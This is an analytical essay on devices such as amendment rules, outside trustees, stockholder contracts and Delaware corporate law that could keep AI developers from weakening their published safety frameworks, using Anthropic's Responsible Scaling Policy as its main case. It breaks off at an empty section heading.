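# Devices for Making AI Safety Commitments Hard to Weaken

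## Why a company's safety promise is easy to weaken

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. A typical entry says that if a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will block such requests and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

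The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can usually rewrite them. A rewrite may fix a mistake or add a protection. It may also weaken the framework, which means lowering what a commitment requires, narrowing when it applies, or removing a check on it. People who worry about weakening have proposed, and in some cases tried, a range of devices against it: amendment rules that are hard to satisfy, trustees with a veto, contracts, court-supervised settlements, approval by a regulator, and money that the company forfeits. All of these are forms of precommitment, a step that someone takes now to make a later choice of their own impossible, harder or more expensive. A promise with almost none of these devices is the easiest place to see what they have to overcome.

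### Who can change the text, and who can enforce it

To amend Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences. The policy does not require the trustees' agreement, review by an outsider, or any delay between publication and effect.

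An outsider who objects when a company weakens its safety policy has little legal basis to sue. Anthropic describes its policy as "our voluntary framework". In American contract law, a promise is generally binding only if someone gave something in return for it, and the public gives nothing in return for a policy on a website. A person who changed her plans because of the promise can sometimes argue that her reliance made it binding (lawyers call this promissory estoppel). But she has to show that her reliance was reasonable, which is hard when the company kept the right to revise the policy. A consumer-protection agency can pursue a company for deceiving the public, but this gives nobody a right to the safeguard itself.

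Statutes do less than one might expect to stop a company from weakening its safety promise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and, as a commenter pointed out under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, to follow it. Taken alone, a duty to follow one's own framework applies to whatever text is in force that day, so a company that amends the framework before acting never breaks it. Anthropic also answers these laws through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite much of its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing what it has filed under the statutes.

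### A promise worth making in year one and worth breaking in year three

A company can sincerely want to make a safety promise and later want to break it, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. If companies always wanted to keep their promises, it would not matter much that those promises are easy to weaken.

Suppose a developer is well ahead of its rivals and considers publicly pledging to pause if its year-three model is dangerous and the safeguards are not ready. The numbers in this example are invented and the units arbitrary. If people believe the pledge, it is worth 30 to the company in year one, because safety-minded engineers take jobs there, customers trust the product, and legislators see less need for a law. If the conditions for a pause are met in year three, pausing would lose the company business but spare it 15 in expected losses from an accident. Breaking the pledge would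 cause a loss of 10 through embarrassment and resignations.

| In year three | Rivals far behind | Rivals close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business lost by pausing | 20 | 40 |
| Accident losses avoided by pausing | 15 | 15 |
| Net cost of pausing | 5 | 25 |
| Cost of breaking the pledge | 10 | 10 |
| Cheaper choice | pause | break the pledge |

When rivals are far behind, the company pauses, because pausing means a loss of 5 and breaking the pledge means a loss of 10. When rivals are close, the loss from pausing rises to 25, so the company breaks the pledge.

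Even if the company knows in year one that its rivals will be close, making the pledge and keeping it is still a good plan. It yields 30 − 25 = 5, while pledging nothing and carrying on yields 0. But by year three the company has collected the 30 and will keep it whatever it does next. Only the 25 and the 10 still affect its choice, so it breaks its word. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best for the planner when announced is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, even if the planner announced it sincerely.

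If the engineers and legislators can make the same calculation in year one, they won't believe the pledge, and the company never gets the 30. The company therefore has its own reason to want a pledge that is hard to break. A device that raised the penalty for breaking the pledge from 10 to anything above 25 would make the pledge believable and leave the company 5 better off than if it had made no pledge.

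Binding is a mistake, however, if it turns out in year three that the pause would avoid no losses, either because the safeguard addressed the wrong danger or because a careless rival would take the lead and the accident would happen anyway. Pausing then reduces the company's payoff by the full 40, so a company with no way out ends at 30 − 40 = −10 without making anyone safer. This trade-off between credibility and flexibility is awkward because the two cases look the same from outside. In both, a company amends its policy and explains that circumstances have changed.

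Nobody has published a real figure for how much business a company would lose by pausing, but there are reasons to think the loss would be large. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company that depends this heavily on new models would lose a lot of revenue by holding one back.

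### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to version 3.0

Anthropic built the 2023 policy out of if-then commitments. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels: ASL-2 for the models it had then, ASL-3 for models that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon, and ASL-4 and above for later systems, which it left largely undefined. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted that sentence to a critic who complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also had an exception for cases where rivals were reckless,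 which was narrow in 2023 and broader from 2024.

The policy did change what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In the same month it issued version 2.2 of the policy, which amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the threats behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the company still weakened the standard in the same month it had to meet it, and the procedure let it do so immediately.

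Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a full rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell short, and kept a duty to delay only in certain situations that depend on where competitors stand. It split the old table of thresholds and safeguards into two columns, one for what the company plans to do regardless of others and one for what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It moved protection of model weights against state-level thieves, which the old policy had described as a future requirement, into the industry column. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

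Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which the company expressly describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks going ahead is justified. Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report only when it covers models above a very high capability bar and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, but the board and the trustees must both approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. The board had to consult the trustees about rewriting the policy itself but did not need their consent.

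Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version of its policy. Thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but they had been slow to do so. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that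 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He had helped to devise such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and he is married to its president. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) concedes that Anthropic let people believe it was binding itself, when it had always been able to revise the text. But he thinks binding itself in that way was a bad idea. In his view, ambitious goals within reach, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), got a busy company working together. The goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that they led to either desperate gambles or ordinary incremental work in the hope that the deadline would slip.

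Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the top thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down alone. Karnofsky's more troubling point is that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. If he is right, a strict promise can distort the measurements that are supposed to trigger it. His account is first-hand, but he is an interested party, so it is better evidence that the pressure existed than that Anthropic resisted it.

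### The critics' reply

Critics answered that people had acted on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company, and that it was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. Another commenter, aysja, wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Hubinger said he had only described the policy's limits and had never claimed they could not change.

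The evidence that people relied on the promise is thin: a written exchange, Habryka's account of private conversations, and several people's descriptions of their own disappointment. Clearly, not everyone was misled. A passage in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, posted on the same forum well before the rewrite, called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause, and predicted that Anthropic would not pause in practice.

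The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was correct. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word when the time came. They disagree about the penalty for changing a policy. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against change. In the example above, that would mean outsiders reduce the penalty from 10 to zero whenever the reasons are good. The critics reply that a promise without that penalty was never a promise. They seem right, at least about the word "commitment", but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the policy.

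Williams and Freund at first opposed Anthropic's decision to loosen its pause promise, but came to accept it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow. They still see a real loss. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of the promise would have drawn heavy scrutiny, and they expect far less reaction if Anthropic concedes in a Risk Report that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will copy the looser commitment without the added disclosure.

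### What has happened since

Three more versions followed within about three months. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI-driven research and said it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In 3.2, it gave the trustees a larger role in external review. In 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.3 was current in Anthropic's (2026) version history as of 1 July 2026.

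The Roadmap has produced at least one clear result. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. This fits Karnofsky's view that reachable goals get done, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it was met.

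Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the policy's threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The situation resembles the one the old promise was meant for, since the threshold descends from the one Karnofsky had named as a trigger for pausing alone under the old text. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold does not by itself require a halt.

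At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would postpone training its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. The delay is some evidence against the gloomier critics and the invented numbers above, since a company with close rivals chose to wait when its policy did not oblige it to. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, though whether six weeks counts is debatable. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can shorten it, and no outsider could have required it.

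### The case against binding

The strictest version of the 2023 policy would have locked in several rules that Anthropic later came to see as wrong. One rule required ASL-3 safeguards once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this level did not call for those safeguards and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Another rule required testing every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones, missed the deadline once by three days, and lengthened the interval to six months. A third rule required a safety margin between current models and the danger threshold, defined as a sixfold increase in scale, but nobody knew how to measure that margin with confidence.

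Errors of this kind can reduce safety as well as waste money. Karnofsky worries that the ASL-3 security push, which focused on stopping large transfers of model weights out of the company's network, drew effort away from duller repairs that would have helped against many threats. Amodei wrote in November that the company had since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which gives this worry a little support, though he considered that number typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. People who carry out a rigid rule are also tempted to satisfy only its letter, and if the rule looks unreasonable, they can turn against safety policies in general.

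Anthropic itself judged whether each of these corrections was needed, and many of them loosened the rules, though the 2024 revision also added the threshold for AI research. The recorded mistakes concern thresholds, test methods and intervals, and none of them shows that it was wrong to promise to stop when safeguards are missing. Anthropic's case against that promise relies on its argument about rivals, which is a forecast, and on the distortions that Karnofsky describes. A device that froze the promise to stop but left the test schedule open to change would have avoided most of the documented errors, provided that someone could draft a clear line between the two.

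Four questions help in comparing the devices. The unaided promise gives a baseline for each.

- Who can block a change? At Anthropic, the board.
- Who can enforce the commitment? Inside the company, its managers and directors. Outside it, in all likelihood, nobody.
- What does it cost to correct a mistake? Very little: a proposal, a board approval and an entry in the changelog, plus whatever the company loses in trust.
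- How can the company avoid the device without openly changing the text? It can find that a model has not quite reached the threshold.

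## Amendment rules: what constitutions show about making change hard

Anthropic's board can weaken the company's safety policy with a single vote. One remedy is entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. People have tried this most often in national constitutions, and researchers have compared the results across more than two centuries.

### The tools

A supermajority rule raises the share of votes needed for a change, which lets a minority block it. Most legislatures need between a bare majority and three quarters of votes to amend the constitution, and two thirds is the most common threshold, according to Ginsburg and Melton (2014) in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*. On a seven-member board, a two-thirds rule requires five votes, so any three directors can block a change.

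Drafters can also require several bodies to agree to a change. In the United States, an amendment usually needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and then approval by three quarters of the states. A second body adds little protection if it answers to the same people as the first.

Norway combines a supermajority with delay. One parliament receives and publishes a proposal, and a later parliament decides on it by a two-thirds vote after a general election. Opponents get time to organise, and supporters have to want the change for years. Greece also puts an election between two parliamentary votes, and requires five years between revisions. But Contiades and Fotiadou argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that the Greek election hardly works as a check, because Greeks choose a party for its general programme. The election therefore lengthens the procedure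 without showing what voters think of the amendment.

*Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) describes a cleverer delay, which Greece applies to changes in its electoral law. If two thirds of parliament support a new electoral law, it applies at the next election. Otherwise it applies only from the election after that, so a bare majority cannot change the rules for the next election. France leaves its electoral system to ordinary legislation, and politicians there switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986.

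Some constitutions make certain clauses unamendable. Norway's 1814 constitution forbids changes that alter its "spirit", and Germany and Tunisia have also protected clauses from amendment. Fiji's 2013 constitution protects its immunity provisions in this way. The value of this device depends on the clause it protects, and it leaves people who badly want a change with no lawful way to get it.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A scheduled review is milder because the rule stays in force while people reconsider it. New York voters, for example, decide every twenty years whether to call a constitutional convention. In a safety policy, a sunset on a safeguard lets a board weaken the policy by doing nothing, while a sunset on an exemption restores the safeguard unless the board acts. A developer that had to loosen a rule quickly could do so for ninety days and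 then need another vote to extend the change.

### What another approver adds

Suppose each approver has an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposed weakening, and all of them must agree. If they decide independently, the chance that the change passes is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of approvers. If they all follow the same lead, perhaps because they rely on the chief executive's briefing, the chance is 80 percent, the same as with one approver. The middle column below assumes that they follow a common lead half the time and decide independently the other half. These probabilities are invented.

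| Approvers | Always independent | Common lead half the time | Always a common lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% | 80% |

The same two-thirds rule is a much weaker barrier to change on a small company board than in a parliament. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, illustrate the effect of group size by imagining that every voter decides by tossing a coin. A change that needs two thirds then passes 50 percent of the time with 3 voters, 34 percent with 6, 19 percent with 12, 8 percent with 24 and less than 1 percent with 100, because the votes of a large group are almost always split close to evenly.

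A supermajority requirement is weaker still if some directors always side with management. If seven directors each vote at random, with even odds, a change that needs five votes passes about 23 percent of the time. If two of the seven are executives who always vote for the change, it needs only three of the other five votes and passes 50 percent of the time, the same as under a simple majority rule with all seven voting at random.

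The arithmetic so far treats every change alike, but an approver who blocks corrections as often as weakenings does not help safety. Suppose instead that each approver accepts 90 percent of good corrections and 30 percent of bad weakenings. Two independent approvers would then pass 81 percent of the corrections and 9 percent of the weakenings, and three would pass 73 percent and 3 percent. Even approvers with good judgment block some useful corrections, and adding approvers blocks more.

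### Binding oneself and binding others

The usual image for precommitment is Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster made the story famous among social scientists in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to doubt that it fits constitutions. People who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their rivals or successors, rather than themselves. Ulysses also had a crew to hold him to his plan, while a nation has nobody outside itself to do that.

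The people who wrote an AI developer's safety policy in 2023 bound themselves to some extent, but they also meant to bind future managers and directors, who never asked for it. There may be excellent reasons to do this, since later managers may care less about safety. But the policy's writers then need some authority over their successors, and wanting to control themselves does not give them that authority.

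Stephen Holmes, in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), defends binding by arguing that limits can enable people to do things. Rules of procedure spare each generation from arguing again about how to make decisions, and a ruler who cannot easily repudiate debts can borrow more. The pledge in the earlier example was attractive for the same reason, since the company gained 30 only if people believed the pledge.

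Jeremy Waldron objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that Ulysses knew in advance that his later self would be wrong, while citizens don't know this about later majorities. Citizens disagree in good faith, and a later majority may have learned something. Entrenchment then lets an older opinion override a newer one. Waldron is defending the right of equal citizens to govern themselves, and a company board has no comparable right, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no vote on it. But his point about learning also applies to companies. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it said it had learned that pausing alone would not help. An amendment rule can slow such a decision down or involve other people in judging it, but it can't show whether the company has given in to temptation or changed its mind for good reasons.

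### Do hard rules last?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They counted a change as an amendment if the people making it followed the existing constitution's procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. Using a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, they estimated that half of constitutions end within 18 years and only 19 percent last 50.

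Elkins and colleagues also estimated how likely each constitution was to be amended under its procedure, with other conditions held at their average. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for those one standard deviation harder to amend. They reason that a leader who cannot adapt a constitution will get rid of it. President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil, whose constitution barred him from re-election in 1938, declared it void in 1937.

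The study measures how long a constitution survives, and a constitution can survive because somebody has removed the promise that mattered. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that lifted the limits on their terms. Their constitutions survived, but that was no help to anyone who cared about the term limits. A promise to stop training a dangerous model is more like a term limit than a constitution, so the study doesn't show that a flexible safety policy is safer.

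The study does support a warning that people who replace a rigid constitution tend to reopen nearly everything in it. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, a replacement constitution correlated with its predecessor at 0.53, while a text after a year of amendments correlated with its earlier version at 0.98. A developer that could not amend one unworkable threshold might scrap the whole policy, including the parts nobody had complained about.

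Researchers also disagree about whether hard amendment rules reduce the number of amendments. Donald Lutz built an early index of amendment difficulty in 1994 from 82 constitutions, those of the fifty American states and 32 countries. He gave each procedural step a score, so that approval by two houses counted as twice as hard as approval by one, and found that constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments. Rosalind Dixon recalls in the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform Transcript* that Lutz ranked the United States Constitution the second hardest to amend, after that of the former Yugoslavia. Other scholars' indices often differ from his and from one another on which constitutions are hard to amend.

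Ginsburg and Melton later doubted the importance of the amendment rules they had once emphasised. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that amendment culture predicted change better than the choice of rule did. This culture is the set of shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, whatever the issue. They could not survey those attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. In their data on 790 constitutions, the features of the formal procedure were never statistically significant. Britain illustrates how culture could matter more than procedure, since politicians there hold back from many constitutional changes although no special procedure stops them.

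Tsebelis thinks the result comes from poor measurement. He argues that a past amendment rate is close to what the study is trying to explain, so including it makes every other cause look weaker. The 790 constitutions also included those of dictatorships, where the text may not bind anybody, and the count gave trivial amendments the same weight as major ones. When he studied 94 democracies and weighted amendments by their significance, countries with more rigid rules made fewer significant amendments. Flexible rules allowed big changes but did not reliably produce them. Contiades and Fotiadou object for a different reason, arguing that a country's attitude to its constitution cannot be reduced to an amendment rate.

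Tsebelis's account seems more useful here, because a developer that wants to keep its safety commitments from being weakened needs only the half of his result that concerns rigid rules. But that half comes from democracies, where courts, parties and voters have their own reasons to uphold the amendment procedure.

### What a company lacks

The people who approve a change inside a company are seldom as separate as Congress and the states. Management writes the proposal and the briefing, the chief executive may sit on the board, and everyone may hold shares that rise when a model ships. The right-hand columns of the table above are therefore more realistic. Whoever elects the directors can also replace those who vote no. Drafters of constitutions worry about this too, but a controlling owner can replace opponents without winning a national election.

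A company also has no electorate to consult between two votes, so a delay is useful only if something else happens during it. Staff can object or leave, outside researchers can test the company's reasons, and customers and governments can respond. They all need to see the proposed text when the delay begins, but Anthropic may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect.

The circumstances that AI safety commitments address also change faster than those that constitutions address. Norway's delayed double vote takes years, but it has not stopped the constitution from changing. Ginsburg and Melton count 316 amendments in 67 different years since 1814, including a gradual extension of the vote from property holders and civil servants to all adults. Anthropic fully rewrote its safety policy within two and a half years of adopting it, then issued three more versions in about three months. Elkins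 and colleagues note that a rigid constitution may suit a society where technology and circumstances change slowly, but may do badly where they change fast.

Detailed rules that are easy to update can limit discretion when the people updating them are trying to control somebody else. *Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2016), which studies national and American state constitutions, finds that such rules are common in democracies. Most democratic constitutions are revised frequently, and their drafters wrote specific texts and kept updating them to leave officials and judges less room for discretion. When a developer's management and board update their own safety policy, however, they are changing rules meant to limit their own discretion. Detail still helps outsiders notice a change, but it doesn't prevent one.

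### A tiered policy, worked through

A drafter can make some provisions of a constitution harder to amend than others. *Tiered Constitutional Design*, by Dixon and Landau, describes this approach as a combination of two familiar models, the short, abstract and rigid constitution and the long, detailed and flexible one. Myanmar's 2008 constitution, for instance, requires the approval of 75 percent of the legislature for any amendment, and also a referendum for certain clauses.

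A safety policy could have three tiers. The middle one below borrows from the Greek electoral law.

| Part of the policy | Who must approve a weakening | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test methods, test intervals, report formats | Simple majority of the board | On publication |
| Capability thresholds and security standards | Simple majority of the board | From the model after next |
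| The duty to stop when safeguards are missing, and these amendment rules | Two thirds of the board plus the outside trustees, in two votes six months apart | After the second vote |

Changes that strengthen the policy would need a simple majority and take effect at once.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold in March, before its safeguards are finished, and the board wants to drop the duty to stop. The board holds a first vote on 1 April and publishes the new wording with its reasons. It cannot hold the second vote before 1 October, and the duty applies until then. Six months is a long wait for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. If two thirds of the directors and the trustees still find the reasons convincing in October, the duty is removed.

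The middle tier exists because a board could otherwise keep the duty to stop but raise the threshold that triggers it. Under this design, Anthropic could have lengthened its test interval from three months to six immediately. The 2025 footnote that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard would not have applied to the model then being released, so the company would have had to protect that model against them or hold it back. This would have been wasteful if Anthropic was right that the threat did not warrant such protection. The 2026 decision to drop the pause promise would have needed the trustees' consent and a second vote. If the first vote had been on 24 February, the second could have come no earlier than late August.

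The delay also limits the damage from a bad promise. In the earlier example, a company locked into a useless pause lost 40 and ended at −10. If that loss builds up evenly over a year, a company that can leave after six months loses 20 and ends at 10. But engineers and legislators who read the amendment rule would see that the pledge guarantees only a six-month pause, with anything longer depending on the approvers, so they would presumably value it at less than 30.

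Someone also has to decide whether a change weakens the policy. A new test may be stricter for one danger and looser for another, and a board that classifies its own amendments will be tempted to call a weakening a technical correction. The trustees could make that decision, though this gives them more work and makes their independence matter more. (Reading the old words in a new way avoids the amendment rules altogether.)

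The amendment rules are in the top tier to stop the board from abolishing the double vote by a simple majority. But a board that adopts a double-vote rule by ordinary resolution can usually repeal it the same way, even if the rule requires a double vote for its own repeal. The company can prevent this by putting the rule somewhere the board cannot change alone, such as its corporate charter.

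## How far a board can bind its successors under Delaware law

The law of the state where a company is incorporated determines which promises its board cannot change alone. Anthropic and OpenAI, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board of directors manages the company, or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, usually called the charter, is the founding document a company files with the state. Bylaws rank below it and mostly deal with meetings, elections and officers. Board resolutions and published policies rank below the bylaws.

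### Why a policy binds no later board

A board adopts a safety policy under its power to manage the company, and the next board can use the same power to change or repeal the policy. A majority of the directors present at a valid meeting is enough to act, and under section 141(b) only the charter or the bylaws can require a larger vote. The two-thirds vote in the tiered policy would therefore have to be in one of those documents to have legal force.

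A stockholder who sued over a board's decision to drop a safeguard would probably lose. Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Under the business judgment rule, which the state explains in *The Delaware Way*, Delaware judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. The rule protects such directors whether they keep an expensive safeguard or drop it after carefully considering the competition.

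### Three attempts to tie a board's hands

Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, tried to bind its next board during a takeover fight in 1998. It already had a poison pill, a plan that lets other stockholders buy shares at a discount if a hostile bidder acquires too many, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive unless the board cancels the plan. Mentor Graphics, a rival, offered $12.125 a share and set out to replace Quickturn's directors. The board responded by changing the plan so that a newly elected board could not cancel it for six months if doing so would help a bidder that had backed the new directors.

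In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held the six-month bar invalid. Under section 141(a), any limit on the board's authority has to be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none. The bar would have kept new directors from fully doing their job on a matter as basic as the sale of the company. The bar was invalid even though it was temporary and seven of the eight directors who adopted it were outsiders.

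Quickturn's board had also amended the bylaws so that a meeting requested by stockholders could not take place for at least 90 days. The trial court upheld that delay, and Mentor did not appeal the point. The company could therefore delay a stockholder meeting but not a new board's use of its powers. The tiered policy's delayed second vote would face the same limit on delaying a new board if it rested on a resolution alone.

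The second case concerned a promise to another company. NCS Healthcare, a pharmacy business, was insolvent and in default on about $350 million of debt when Genesis Health Ventures offered to buy it. Genesis had lost an earlier deal to a late bid from Omnicare, so it insisted on certainty this time. NCS's board agreed to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if the board changed its mind. The agreement had no fiduciary out, a clause that lets directors withdraw from a deal if their duties require it. Two stockholders with over 65 percent of the votes irrevocably promised to vote in favour.

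Omnicare then offered the stockholders cash worth more than twice the market value of the Genesis shares they were due to receive. The board recommended rejecting Genesis, but the outcome of the vote was already certain. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the arrangement was unenforceable without an effective fiduciary out, because it shut out other bids and forced the result on the remaining stockholders. The court split three to two, and *Delaware Supreme Court Strikes Down Absolute Lock-Up of Merger* (2003), a client memo from the law firm Willkie, called the ruling controversial.

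The dissenting judges warned that a ban on firm promises can prevent deals. Genesis might have walked away without such a promise, just as the engineers in the earlier example would not have believed a pledge that the company could drop. *Omnicare's Silver Lining* (2014) defends part of the decision by treating the ban as a precommitment. Directors who cannot legally lock up a sale have more bargaining power, because a bidder gains nothing by demanding a lock-up.

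In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court applied a similar limit to bylaws. A union pension fund that owned stock in the software company CA proposed a bylaw requiring CA to reimburse the reasonable expenses of stockholders who won board seats for their own candidates. The court accepted that stockholders could propose bylaws about election procedure. But it held this one unlawful as written, because directors would have had to pay even when their fiduciary duties required them to refuse, for instance when someone had run a campaign out of a personal grudge.

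Delaware's legislature later enacted section 113, which authorises bylaws on election expenses. No comparable section authorises a bylaw about releasing AI models, and such a bylaw is harder to defend than the one in *CA*. It would control what directors decide about the company's products, whereas the court in *CA* thought bylaws should mainly set out how directors decide.

### Contracts with stockholders: Moelis and the 2024 amendment

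Large investors also limited boards by signing contracts with the company. Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014 and kept 96.8 percent of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The company also signed an agreement that let him approve or block a wide range of board decisions, select a majority of the directors and decide who sat on any board committee, according to Justia's summary of *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*.

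A pension fund that owned stock sued in March 2023. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, ruled that the approval rights violated section 141(a). Agreements like this were common, but he wrote that "the statute prevails" when it conflicts with market practice.

Delaware courts allow some contracts that restrict a company. In another dispute over a founder's approval rights, the Court of Chancery said that similar terms "could well be valid in a commercial agreement" but violated section 141(a) in a contract about governance. For example, a bank can make a borrower promise not to sell its factory without permission, because the promise protects a loan rather than controlling how the borrower is run.

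The Delaware General Assembly responded to the *Moelis* ruling within months by passing *SB313*, which added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter. Despite section 141(a), a company may now contract with current or prospective stockholders to ban itself from specified actions, to require someone's consent before it acts, or to promise that particular people will act or refrain from acting. The contract cannot contradict the charter or do anything a charter could not lawfully do. *DealLawyers.com*'s post *Stockholders Agreements* (2026) describes the 2024 amendments as significant and controversial.

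The amendment matters to a developer that wants to bind future boards, because the present board can sign such a contract without a vote of the stockholders as a whole, and later boards inherit it. The section sets no minimum shareholding for the other party and does not specify whose consent a contract may require. On its face, a foundation with one share could hold the company to a promise not to release any model above a certain capability until an outside testing body approves. A court could still ask whether the directors broke their fiduciary duties by signing.

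On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling without deciding whether the approval rights had been lawful. It asked whether the rights were void, meaning that nobody could ever make them valid, or only voidable, meaning that a stockholder had to object in time. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, the test was whether the company had any lawful means of achieving the same thing. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* notes that a charter amendment would have worked, so the rights were only voidable.

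The pension fund had waited too long to sue, because its claims dated from 2014 and the court used a three-year limit as its guide, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the decision will make such challenges harder in practice. A stockholder who dislikes a safety contract may therefore have to challenge it early. This helps a developer that wants to be bound, but it would equally protect a contract that let a founder overrule the company's safety staff.

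### What the charter can do

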